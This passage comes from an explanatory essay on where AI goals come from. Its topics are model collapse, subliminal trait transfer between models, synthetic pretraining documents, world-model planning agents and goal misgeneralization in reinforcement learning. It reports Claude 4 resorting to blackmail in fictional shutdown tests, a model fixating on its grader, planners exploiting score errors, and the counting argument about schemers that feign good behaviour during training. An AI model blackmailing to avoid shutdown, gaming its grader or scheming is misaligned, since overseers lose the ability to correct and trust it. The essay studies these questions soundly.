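This is the worst case, in which each generation's data replace the data before them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if the synthetic data accumulate alongside the original human data. Other researchers think that accumulation only delays it. If every generation adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, human text makes up only a tenth of the total after nine generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes work in which regularly adding new human data prevented collapse, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it.

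The disagreement is partly about definitions, and one group of researchers has counted eight. A model's overall error may stop growing even though the model has lost many unusual opinions and characters, and that loss could matter more than overall error for a question about goals.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the link between collapse and iterated learning on two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping only the 70% of passages that scored best on reading-comprehension, consistency and summarization tests prevented the decline, but keeping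 a random 70% did not.

According to the proof, a chain that keeps restarting from the same pretrained model should eventually produce text like that model's own. One likely reason it got worse instead is that Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, a common setting that makes likely tokens even more likely than the model learned. Suppose two words start with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and each generation perfectly learns the word frequencies in its training data. Sampling at this temperature alone would reduce the less common word to about one use in 800 after five generations. The researchers also excluded the least likely tokens, which would remove the word even sooner.

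These experiments measured grammar, not goals. If the same pattern holds for character, filtering for usefulness would preserve the human traits that make text useful but do little to preserve the others.

Model collapse alone is unlikely to lead to alien goals. It mostly removes what is rare, and the common human characters should be among the last to disappear. Developers also have a reason to prevent it, because a collapsed model writes badly. They would have less warning if a model's character changed but its writing stayed as good as before.

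### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering works only if the checker can recognize what the data will teach. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can be hard because of an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which a prompt tells a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The lists never mention cats, but a "student" model fine-tuned on them sometimes starts to name cats as its favorite animal.

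Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the two models' shared starting weights. A preference for cats slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for everything it writes, including numbers. When a student with the same starting weights learns to match those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, and it picks up some of the preference. This explanation fits their finding that the effect was largely absent when the models started from different weights.

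Later researchers found the effect between different models, though it was usually much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of the students were more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than any control was, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining text in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, and the typical gain among them was only 0.8 points.

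Results for larger models from different companies are mixed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that favored cats wrote a million number lists. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another model, OLMo. Researchers also dispute whether the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the network. Tang and colleagues observed it without LoRA, at least in a small model.

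Part of the signal is simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made lists that matched these frequencies but were otherwise random, and the lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5 to 36% in another. Removing such a signal would be hard, because a checker would have to know which number frequencies were suspicious.

Subliminal learning means that data without any human content can still carry some human influence. If an older model acquired a kind character from human text, its number lists might pass on a little of that kindness to a newer version of itself. But they might also pass on a fixation on graders it had picked up during reinforcement learning (RL). The effect is strongest between models that descend from the same pretrained network, where developers may be least suspicious.

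Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colors, so their experiments don't show how easily a goal would pass from one model to another. They did find that some teachers with much the same measured preference passed on quite different amounts of it, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed it. A developer who tests an older model's values may therefore still not know what a newer model will learn from the older one's data.

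### Documents that strengthen a wanted character

Synthetic text can also make a good character more likely than ordinary human text does. The pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues are the clearest case. They had AI models write nearly 15 million documents about AI systems facing serious choices, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. The AI behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and each set made up about 1% of the training text for one model. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations.

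| Pretraining text | Bad choices, on topics the documents covered | Bad choices, on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row poses a difficulty for the human-text objection, because models behaved better when they were trained on less of what people write about AI. Human text may make human-like characters likely in general but still give a model a poor idea of how an AI character behaves. The fourth row shows that a fairly small amount of synthetic text can more than make up for this.

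The difference remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on the good documents made 9% bad choices, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The good documents also worked when added only in the last 1% of pretraining, giving 15.2% bad choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Surprisingly, the post-trained model that had seen the bad documents also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away once a model has a clear idea of it.

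These are multiple-choice tests of fairly small models, and picking the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The post-training also included no RL with verifiable rewards, so the results don't show whether the good character would persist through the kind of training that made o3 more concerned with its grader.

Kutasov and colleagues worked with larger models and included some RL. They studied why Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where it faced shutdown. They concluded that its safety training had been mostly ordinary chat, so in unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story, and stories about AI often go badly. In one related test, it misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

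Anthropic tried to change these expectations with documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs. AI models wrote both, and many of the stories just described difficult conversations with users. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A different dataset, in which users describe their own ethical dilemmas and Claude advises them, worked even better. An earlier Claude model wrote each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. People wrote the principles that the earlier model applied, so this synthetic data probably carried more deliberate human influence than a random web page.

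The improvement from the documents lasted through RL, and behavior continued to get better. But the RL rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. Testing that would show much more about how well a strengthened prior survives further training.

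### Data from programs

Program-generated data go furthest in removing human content, and some researchers want them partly for that reason. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, list human biases among the problems with natural language. They trained models on cellular automata, grids of symbols in which each cell repeatedly changes according to its neighbors. A small network with random weights sets the rule for each grid, and the language model has to work out that rule to predict what comes next.

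After a warm-up on 164 million tokens of these grids, the models trained on ordinary human text and code. Their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was up to 6% lower than that of models without the warm-up. The grids also worked better as a warm-up than 1.6 billion tokens of human text.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) are much more skeptical in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They reproduced a gain of 5.4%, but the gap closed when they set the initial weights differently. With total computing held equal, training partly on program-generated data never beat training only on human text, even when they had just 100 million tokens of human text and had to repeat them many times. Their models also forgot what they had learned from the programs once training on human text began. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented the forgetting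 but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of human text.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) is more positive about abstract data as a complement to ordinary text, and reports benefits that last through later fine-tuning. There is a good reason to expect a complement and not a replacement, though. Cowsik and colleagues, whose self-play networks trained only on program output, suggest this formula for a network's prediction error:

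error = E + A/N^α + B/C^β + D/U^γ

N is the size of the network, C is how much it has learned about a particular world, and U is how much universal structure it has been trained on. The other letters are constants. Running more programs increases U but not C, so the error from having learned nothing about people remains.

A little human influence can return through the choice of programs. In *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates training data. The researchers score each version by training a network on its output and then fine-tuning that network on language or code. The best programs let networks match the results of hand-designed data with 9 to 33% fewer fine-tuning steps. The language model learned about useful programs largely from people, and the texts used for scoring also come largely from people. But this influence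 concerns which patterns are worth learning, so a network could benefit from it without encountering a description of a character or a promise.

Nearly all of this work so far uses program output to prepare models for training on human text. If that later training overwrites the earlier lessons as thoroughly as Stern and colleagues found, the usual human-text prior should still form. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all of the pretraining on synthetic data and then teach the model language from a small, curated collection of human writing. The model would still encounter human characters, but far fewer, and whoever chose the collection would have a lot of control over which ones.

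## Agents that plan with a world model

A language model's predictions directly become its output, whereas an agent that plans with a world model uses predictions only to work out what its actions would lead to. A separate component determines which results the agent pursues, so it could learn a great deal about people from human data without acquiring any of their goals.

### Prediction, score and search

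The simplest agent that plans with a world model has three components. The world model predicts the result of a proposed series of actions. A score, which researchers also call a reward, a cost or an energy, rates the predicted result. A planner compares many proposals and carries out the one with the best score.

Suppose a household robot has three possible plans for carrying a cup of coffee past a vase. Its world model estimates how likely each plan is to deliver the coffee and to break the vase. The last three columns give each plan's average points under three different scores.

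| Plan | Coffee arrives | Vase breaks | +1 for coffee | +1 for coffee, −1 for a broken vase | +1 for a broken vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across the room | 95% | 40% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Go around | 85% | 1% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Drive into the table | 5% | 98% | 0.05 | −0.93 | 0.98 |

Each score selects a different plan from the same predictions. The designers could make a careful agent destructive by changing a line of code, without making it any worse at predicting or planning. In Bostrom's terms, the world model and planner supply the intelligence and the score supplies the final goal, so this design nearly builds in orthogonality. That supports the possibility reading, but it doesn't show which scores developers will choose or be able to write.

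The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a design of this kind while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides the score into an intrinsic cost, which the designers fix and training can't change, and a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms, so the total cost of a state s is

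C(s) = Σ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

where the IC terms belong to the intrinsic cost and the TC terms to the critic. The agent looks for actions that keep the total low. A further module, the configurator, adjusts the weights u and v to suit the current task. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, everything except the planner and the intrinsic cost is a trained neural network. LeCun writes that the design of the intrinsic cost "determines the nature of the agent's behavior".

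### From a camera image to a movement

Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) built part of this design for a robot arm in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained a network on over a million hours of internet video to predict a compressed description of the hidden parts of each clip. Because it doesn't predict pixels, the network can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. They then froze this network and trained a second one, the world model, on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how each movement of the arm would change the description of the scene.

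To pick up a cup, the system works like this:

1. It receives a camera image of the scene and a goal image that shows the cup in the gripper, and converts both into descriptions, which are long lists of numbers.
2. The planner draws 800 random movements.
3. The world model predicts the description that would follow each movement.
4. The score is the distance between the predicted description and the goal description, found by adding up the absolute differences between their numbers.
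5. The planner centers its next random draw on the movements that came closest. It does ten rounds of this, which takes about 16 seconds.
6. The arm makes the selected movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

The researchers never gave the system a reward. They can change its goal by giving it a different goal image, without changing the weights of either network. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also highlights this ability to plan without task-specific training.

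People still did some of the planning. For the system to move an object to a new place, they had to give it three goal images in sequence, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. Longer plans are hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. LeCun's paper assigns the choice of subgoals to the configurator, but leaves open how it would learn to choose them.

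### How goals leak into predictions

In practice, a world model depends partly on the goals behind its training data. If the coffee robot has always avoided the table, its training data contains few collisions, and its world model may predict them badly. If the robot were then given a score that rewards broken vases, it would try to break them before it had learned how. Assran and colleagues had a mild version of this problem, and limited each movement to about 13 centimeters because larger movements were rare in the training data.

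*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to predict Minecraft, a video game in which players explore, gather materials and make tools, from recordings of people playing it. A version trained only on the game's ordinary landscape made poor predictions when started in the Nether, an underworld of lava. Adding videos of the unfamiliar places to the training data mostly solved this, even without records of which keys the players had pressed there. The model applied what it had learned about the controls elsewhere, and got 76 to 80% of the gain in accuracy that videos with full records of the key presses would have given.

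Predictions can also be biased toward success. Suppose a tenth of all jumps over lava fail, but the developers train the world model only on recordings in which the player went on to find a diamond. None of those players fell in, so the model will predict that jumping is safe. Hafner and colleagues avoided this by training the predictions on a general sample of play and using the successful recordings to train actions. They also kept information about the current task from reaching the part of the network that predicts the future, because the model might otherwise have learned that an agent looking for diamonds tends to find them.

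Other parts of a planning agent depend on the goal by design. In LeCun's design, a critic learns to predict one particular intrinsic cost, and a fast policy learns to imitate the planner's choices so that the agent can act without planning. If the designers changed the intrinsic cost, the critic and the policy would reflect the old cost until they were retrained, and the agent might keep some of its old behavior.

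### Learning what people do and learning to do it

Human data can train an agent's predictions or its actions, and this difference matters more than the amount of data for the human-text objection. The robot videos are a good example because people operated the arm by remote control. Assran and colleagues used the recordings to teach their world model what happens when the arm moves. They also used the same collection to train Octo, an existing robot model, by behavior cloning, which means training a network to copy the recorded actions.

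| Task | Octo (copies actions) | V-JEPA 2 (predicts and plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, and the two systems differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison of copying and planning. But the results do show that an agent can use recordings of people without imitating them. If the operators always moved cups gently, Octo would tend to do the same, while V-JEPA 2 would do so only if gentle movements brought the scene closer to the goal image. V-JEPA 2's training data also included failed attempts, which are as useful as successes for learning what a movement does.

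Octo didn't simply adopt the operators' goals either. During training, the researchers treated a later frame from each recording as the goal, so Octo learned how a person would get from one image to another. The person who supplies the image still chooses the goal. Copying people's actions therefore teaches a model how they act more reliably than it gives the model their goals.

V-JEPA 2 can also predict what people will do. With a small add-on trained to name the next action in videos of people cooking, it did 44% better than the previous best system. In one clip, it correctly predicted that the cook would wash the sink, but making that prediction would not give a robot arm the goal of washing a sink.

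### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes generalizes this point in *Foom & Doom 2*. When a language model in pretraining observes that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" in the same place. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behavior, because nothing like it happens in a brain. When people watch someone else, they learn to predict sights and sounds, but they act by sending commands to their own muscles. On his account, people often imitate others because they want to, and they are more likely to imitate people they admire than people they despise.

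Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed, who queues and gets an ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds. This gives the observer a reason to queue only if they already want ice cream. They might also learn what Ahmed wants without caring whether he gets it, just as hunters can understand what their prey wants. In Byrnes's terms, the observer has learned only "is", not "ought".

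Byrnes expects future AI to be less like today's language models and more like MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. Such an AI would learn a lot about human values from human text without adopting them. He adds that having good selfish reasons to cooperate in 95% of situations doesn't lead an agent to cooperate in the other 5%. This applies particularly well to a planner that works out its best action from scratch each time. A fast policy trained on the planner's past choices might cooperate out of habit in the other 5%.

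The argument depends on prediction and action being separate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, compares Dreamer 4's training with a language model's and notes that in a language model the policy and the world model are the same model. Byrnes is convincing about agents whose policy and world model are separate and whose score contains nothing learned from people. For those agents, the human-text objection gives no reason to expect human goals, even if the world model was trained on every book ever written. He also expects such agents to be ruthless by default. That expectation is a version of the likelihood reading, and it depends on what the agents' scores reward.

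### Built-in objectives and guardrails

LeCun accepts that human goals won't arise on their own in his design, and proposes to build them in. The intrinsic cost could make an agent find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Other terms would act as guardrails, for example by penalizing the agent for wielding a dangerous tool. Because training can't alter the intrinsic cost, the agent shouldn't drift towards bad behavior as it learns. LeCun also warns against letting the configurator change these terms in complicated ways, since that could make the agent's basic drives hard to control.

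With this design, engineers would know which component contained the objective and could replace it without retraining the world model. That is an advantage over a language model, whose goals, if it has any, are spread through billions of weights. LeCun has compared the remaining work to making turbojets reliable, which engineers did by continually refining them.

Byrnes has criticized the proposal in detail. LeCun's list of possible drives includes hunger, pain and curiosity, and an agent that dislikes running low on power has a reason to stop people from controlling its electricity supply. LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. He means this as reassurance, and it is close to the orthogonality thesis. But Bostrom's point about subgoals still applies, because control over resources helps with almost any goal.

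The kinder drives have a different problem. Nobody knows how to write them as code. A programmer can measure battery charge, but no sensor measures human joy. Developers might ask people to label videos of joy and pain, train a network to predict the labels, and freeze the network as part of the intrinsic cost. But as Byrnes points out, people on a permanent morphine drip might look joyful and thank the robot, and so might people in a video the robot made for itself.

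Freezing the score may not keep its meaning fixed. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is computed from descriptions of the world produced by networks that keep learning. If a number that indicated a person in pain comes to indicate something else, the same frozen formula will respond to the wrong thing. A reader of Byrnes's critique suggested making the world model learn slowly enough for the other components, and the people overseeing it, to keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the design itself.

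Guardrails also depend on the predictions. Suppose the penalty for injuring someone is 100, and a shortcut that risks injury gains the agent 0.05. If the world model puts the chance of injury at one in 10,000, the expected penalty is 0.01 and the agent takes the shortcut. If the true chance is one in 50, the expected penalty should have been 2. The guardrail would have failed because the training data contained few injuries, even though no one had tampered with it.

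LeCun and Byrnes have argued publicly, but both think that such an agent's goals would come from its score, and that a score could in principle make it kind. LeCun treats writing that score as ordinary engineering, while Byrnes considers it an unsolved problem and works on it himself. Byrnes's case is stronger so far, because LeCun names the drives he wants in his paper but doesn't specify how to compute them.

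### When a planner finds the errors in a score

Any learned score will be wrong about some situations, and a planner makes those errors matter more than their frequency suggests. Suppose one plan in a million gets the highest score but has a terrible result. A planner that draws 1,000 plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that draws ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it because of its score. A better planner is therefore more dangerous if the score stays the same.

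Real planners can find such plans sooner because they search near whatever scored well before. This requires no intent to deceive, since the planner can't distinguish a plan that exploits an error from an excellent one.

In one test of V-JEPA 2, the predictions and score together produced a harmless error. The correct movement was 0.1 units in a certain direction, but the best-scoring movement was only about 0.05. The robot arm could still reach its goal because it took a new image after each movement and planned again. Frequent replanning works when mistakes are small and reversible, but it helps less if the first bad action does serious damage or if the score is also wrong for the new image.

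### Language models as judges

Developers could instead have a language model score the predicted outcomes. This would bring human concepts back into the objective, because the language model has learned from human text what people mean by "fair" or "cruel". A goal could then be a sentence instead of a picture. Assran and colleagues think language would often be a more natural way to state goals, and they have already connected their video network to a language model that answers questions about videos. Hafner and colleagues note that Dreamer 4 could easily take its tasks as text.

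A language model would probably detect that the people on the morphine drip are not flourishing, which a network trained to detect smiles would miss. This is a serious answer to the claim that nobody can write down human values, since developers would no longer have to. But the agent would pursue the judge's approval, and the judge's understanding of kindness would matter only through its scores. The planner would search for outcomes that the judge overrates, including outcomes very unlike anything in human text, where the judge is least reliable.

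This problem is worse because V-JEPA 2 scores 8,000 candidate movements for every action, or about 500 a second, and using a large language model to judge each one would take a lot of computation. Developers would be tempted to train a small, fast network to imitate the judge, and that network would add its own errors. The judge would also have to work from the world model's compressed descriptions, so it couldn't consider anything they left out.

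The human-text prior could offer more protection if the language model also proposed the plans. If the model proposes a plan with probability p, and the planner picks the best of k independent proposals, the chance of choosing that plan is at most k × p. With 100 proposals, a plan that the model proposes one time in a million has at most a 0.01% chance of being chosen, however highly it scores. This limit no longer holds once the planner modifies the proposals, which is also how it would find plans better than any a person would suggest.

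### Hybrids trained on human actions

Dreamer 4 combines human data with planning-like training in a different way. Its developers used 2,541 hours of recorded play, and the recordings influenced almost every part of the agent:

1. The network learned to predict the game from the videos and the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. It learned to copy the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as obtaining a certain item, and to predict when a task's reward would arrive.
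3. The developers froze a copy of this imitation policy. They then trained the policy with RL inside the world model, so that it practiced in predicted video and never touched the real game.
4. A KL penalty held the policy near the frozen copy, to keep its behavior reasonable.

At test time, Dreamer 4 acts directly from its trained policy, without comparing plans before each move. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The practice helped most on the hardest tasks, where copying people worked least well.

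The penalty in step 4 works much like the human anchor in Diplomacy. It would also discourage the agent from exploiting the learned reward, as long as human players rarely acted in similar ways. But as with language models, this protection would shrink if developers weakened the penalty to get better performance.

Even with a strong penalty, Dreamer 4 inherited the players' methods more than their motives. People play Minecraft out of curiosity, to show off or to spend time with friends, but the agent was rewarded only for completing the task. A hybrid trained on human actions in a wider range of situations, including ones where people gave up a reward to help someone, would probably inherit more of their motives.

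### The main projects in late 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now pursues his design at a startup, AMI Labs. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported in July that he regards large language models as a dead end. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the company's funding at $1.03 billion, but described current models of the kind LeCun favors as brittle. According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), AMI Labs wasn't discussing products in September, and Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now leads world models there, said the company was in a "research and building phase".

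World Labs, the company of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, announced its Atlas model that month. *Atlas* (2026) describes a single network, trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data, that generates scenes and reconstructs real ones. The company hopes such models will help robots plan. Atlas is closer to an agent's predictive component than to a complete agent, so whoever adds a score and a planner will decide what it is used to pursue.

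Researchers are also trying to make world models less dependent on the situations they were trained in. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a world model that responds to mismatches while it plans, such as an object weighing less than expected. If this works well, an agent given a new goal could correct its predictions as it went, and its knowledge would be less tied to its earlier goals.

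## What determines goals in reinforcement learning from scratch

The designers of a planning agent can read its goal from the function it uses to score outcomes, and they can change the goal by replacing that function. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL) from scratch usually has no component that designers can read and replace this way. Its designers write a reward function, and training adjusts a randomly initialized network until it earns a lot of reward, but the reward function stays outside the network. The agent learns its goal during training, and that goal may differ from what the designers rewarded.

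When two behaviors earn the same reward, which one a network learns depends largely on its starting point. A randomly initialized network has no human habits, so the outcome depends on its inductive bias and the actions it happens to try early in training. People still influence the outcome by choosing the reward, the training situations and the kind of network. For AlphaZero, any gap between the reward and the learned goal hardly mattered, because the program only played board games.

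### A coin that moved

The best-known demonstration of such a gap uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level.

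The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. The reward function was correct, since the coin was worth 10 points wherever it was. But during training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward.

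An agent that runs right will often hit a moved coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned instead. Like many RL agents, it had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stayed near the wall. In all 114 cases where it got that far, it went through and kept running right. Training had given the actor and the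 critic different goals, neither of which the designers wanted.

In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent pursued keys as if they were the goal rather than a means of opening chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

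Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes like these when the substitutes are easier to detect than the real goal or come up more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. The learned goals differed from what the designers intended but were far from random, because each had correlated with reward during training, whereas a goal of running left would have earned none.

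### What the training levels leave open

A little variety in training can remove this kind of ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was in a random place in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

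Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when ordinary RL can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse earns up to 1 point for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in that one maze, or 0.001 on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can produce a mouse that goes to the corner wherever the cheese is.

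Let α be the share of training levels in which the wrong goal leads to clearly worse behavior, and let ε be the shortfall at which training stops. If α ≤ ε, an agent that wholly pursues the wrong goal can count as fully trained. The proof shows only that this can happen, not that it is likely, because it leaves out the network's bias towards some solutions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that choosing levels by regret avoids the problem. Regret is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep that maximum low. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary shows it only mazes with the cheese somewhere else, and its average regret rises from 0.001 to as much as 1. A perfect cheese-seeker has no regret in any maze, so an agent whose maximum regret is within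 ε of zero has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of mazes, including whatever mix it meets after training.

In the experiments, regret-based training methods led to the right goal more often than standard training did, but still failed in some cases. The proof also assumes that designers can produce the situations that distinguish the two goals, and that the reward is correct in those situations. Designers can easily move cheese around a maze, but it would be much harder to give a powerful agent thousands of real chances to take control from them during training.

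### Preferences that nobody trained

When several goals are consistent with training, the network's design helps determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color influenced its choice more than shape did.

In a larger set of experiments, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more. They trained agents in small mazes to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies to reach a second kind. This gave them 108 agents with different training histories. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes, including colors and shapes that no agent had seen, and ran each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times.

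Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences between two objects, because each of these agents had only ever had one object in its maze. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving every object a score and assuming that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting. These agents had no human text to learn from, but they had something like a ranking of objects they had never been rewarded for reaching.

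The order of training also mattered. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second one, even if the second goal didn't share those features. When both goals were crosses, agents valued crosses more and the second goal's color less than they would have otherwise. Early RL therefore influenced which goals later training produced, as pretraining does for a language model. Brown and Young could predict a new agent's preferences fairly well by simulating how a few numbers change over its training history.

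These experiments all used eight-by-eight mazes, so they don't show what a capable agent would prefer. The conflicting results on color and shape also suggest that a bias measured in one setting may not hold in another.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the inner workings of one of Langosco's agents, which had trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. The researchers could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from just three measures of distance. The agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for how many steps away it was.

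About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. By raising just one number out of 32,768, the researchers could often make the agent walk elsewhere and ignore the real cheese. Changing the number worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also have been involved. The agent had at least two goals, and its surroundings affected which one it followed.

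### Counting possible goals

The CoinRun agents could only acquire goals that went along with reward. A more capable agent might escape this limit by working out that it is in training and behaving well for tactical reasons. Researchers call such an agent a schemer. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument about schemers, which runs roughly like this:

1. An agent that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
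2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now helps it pursue that goal later.
3. So there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer on all 992 examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on nearly all other pairs. If training picked one at random, the network would have memorized the examples without learning addition. In fact, it learned to add pairs it had never seen.

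Networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, although their weights were often close to those of networks that generalized well. Ordinary training found a solution that generalized well even though these bad solutions existed.

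According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. The probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if the only two possibilities are that an event happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives any event a 50% chance.

They also question whether an AI has a "goal slot" that training could fill at random. In their view, a network learns many habits suited to different contexts, and a goal is people's summary of those habits. Mini's maze agent partly supports this view, since its goals were spread over many parts of the network and depended on context. But the researchers could also redirect the agent by changing one number, as one would expect if it had something like a slot. An agent that plans with a world model can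 have a literal slot, although its designers fill it on purpose.

This reply does not rely on human text, since the adding network learned from digits. It depends on which solution gradient descent finds when several fit the training data. If developers stopped using human text, the prior-based objection would lose its premise, but assuming that all goals are equally likely would still be a mistake.

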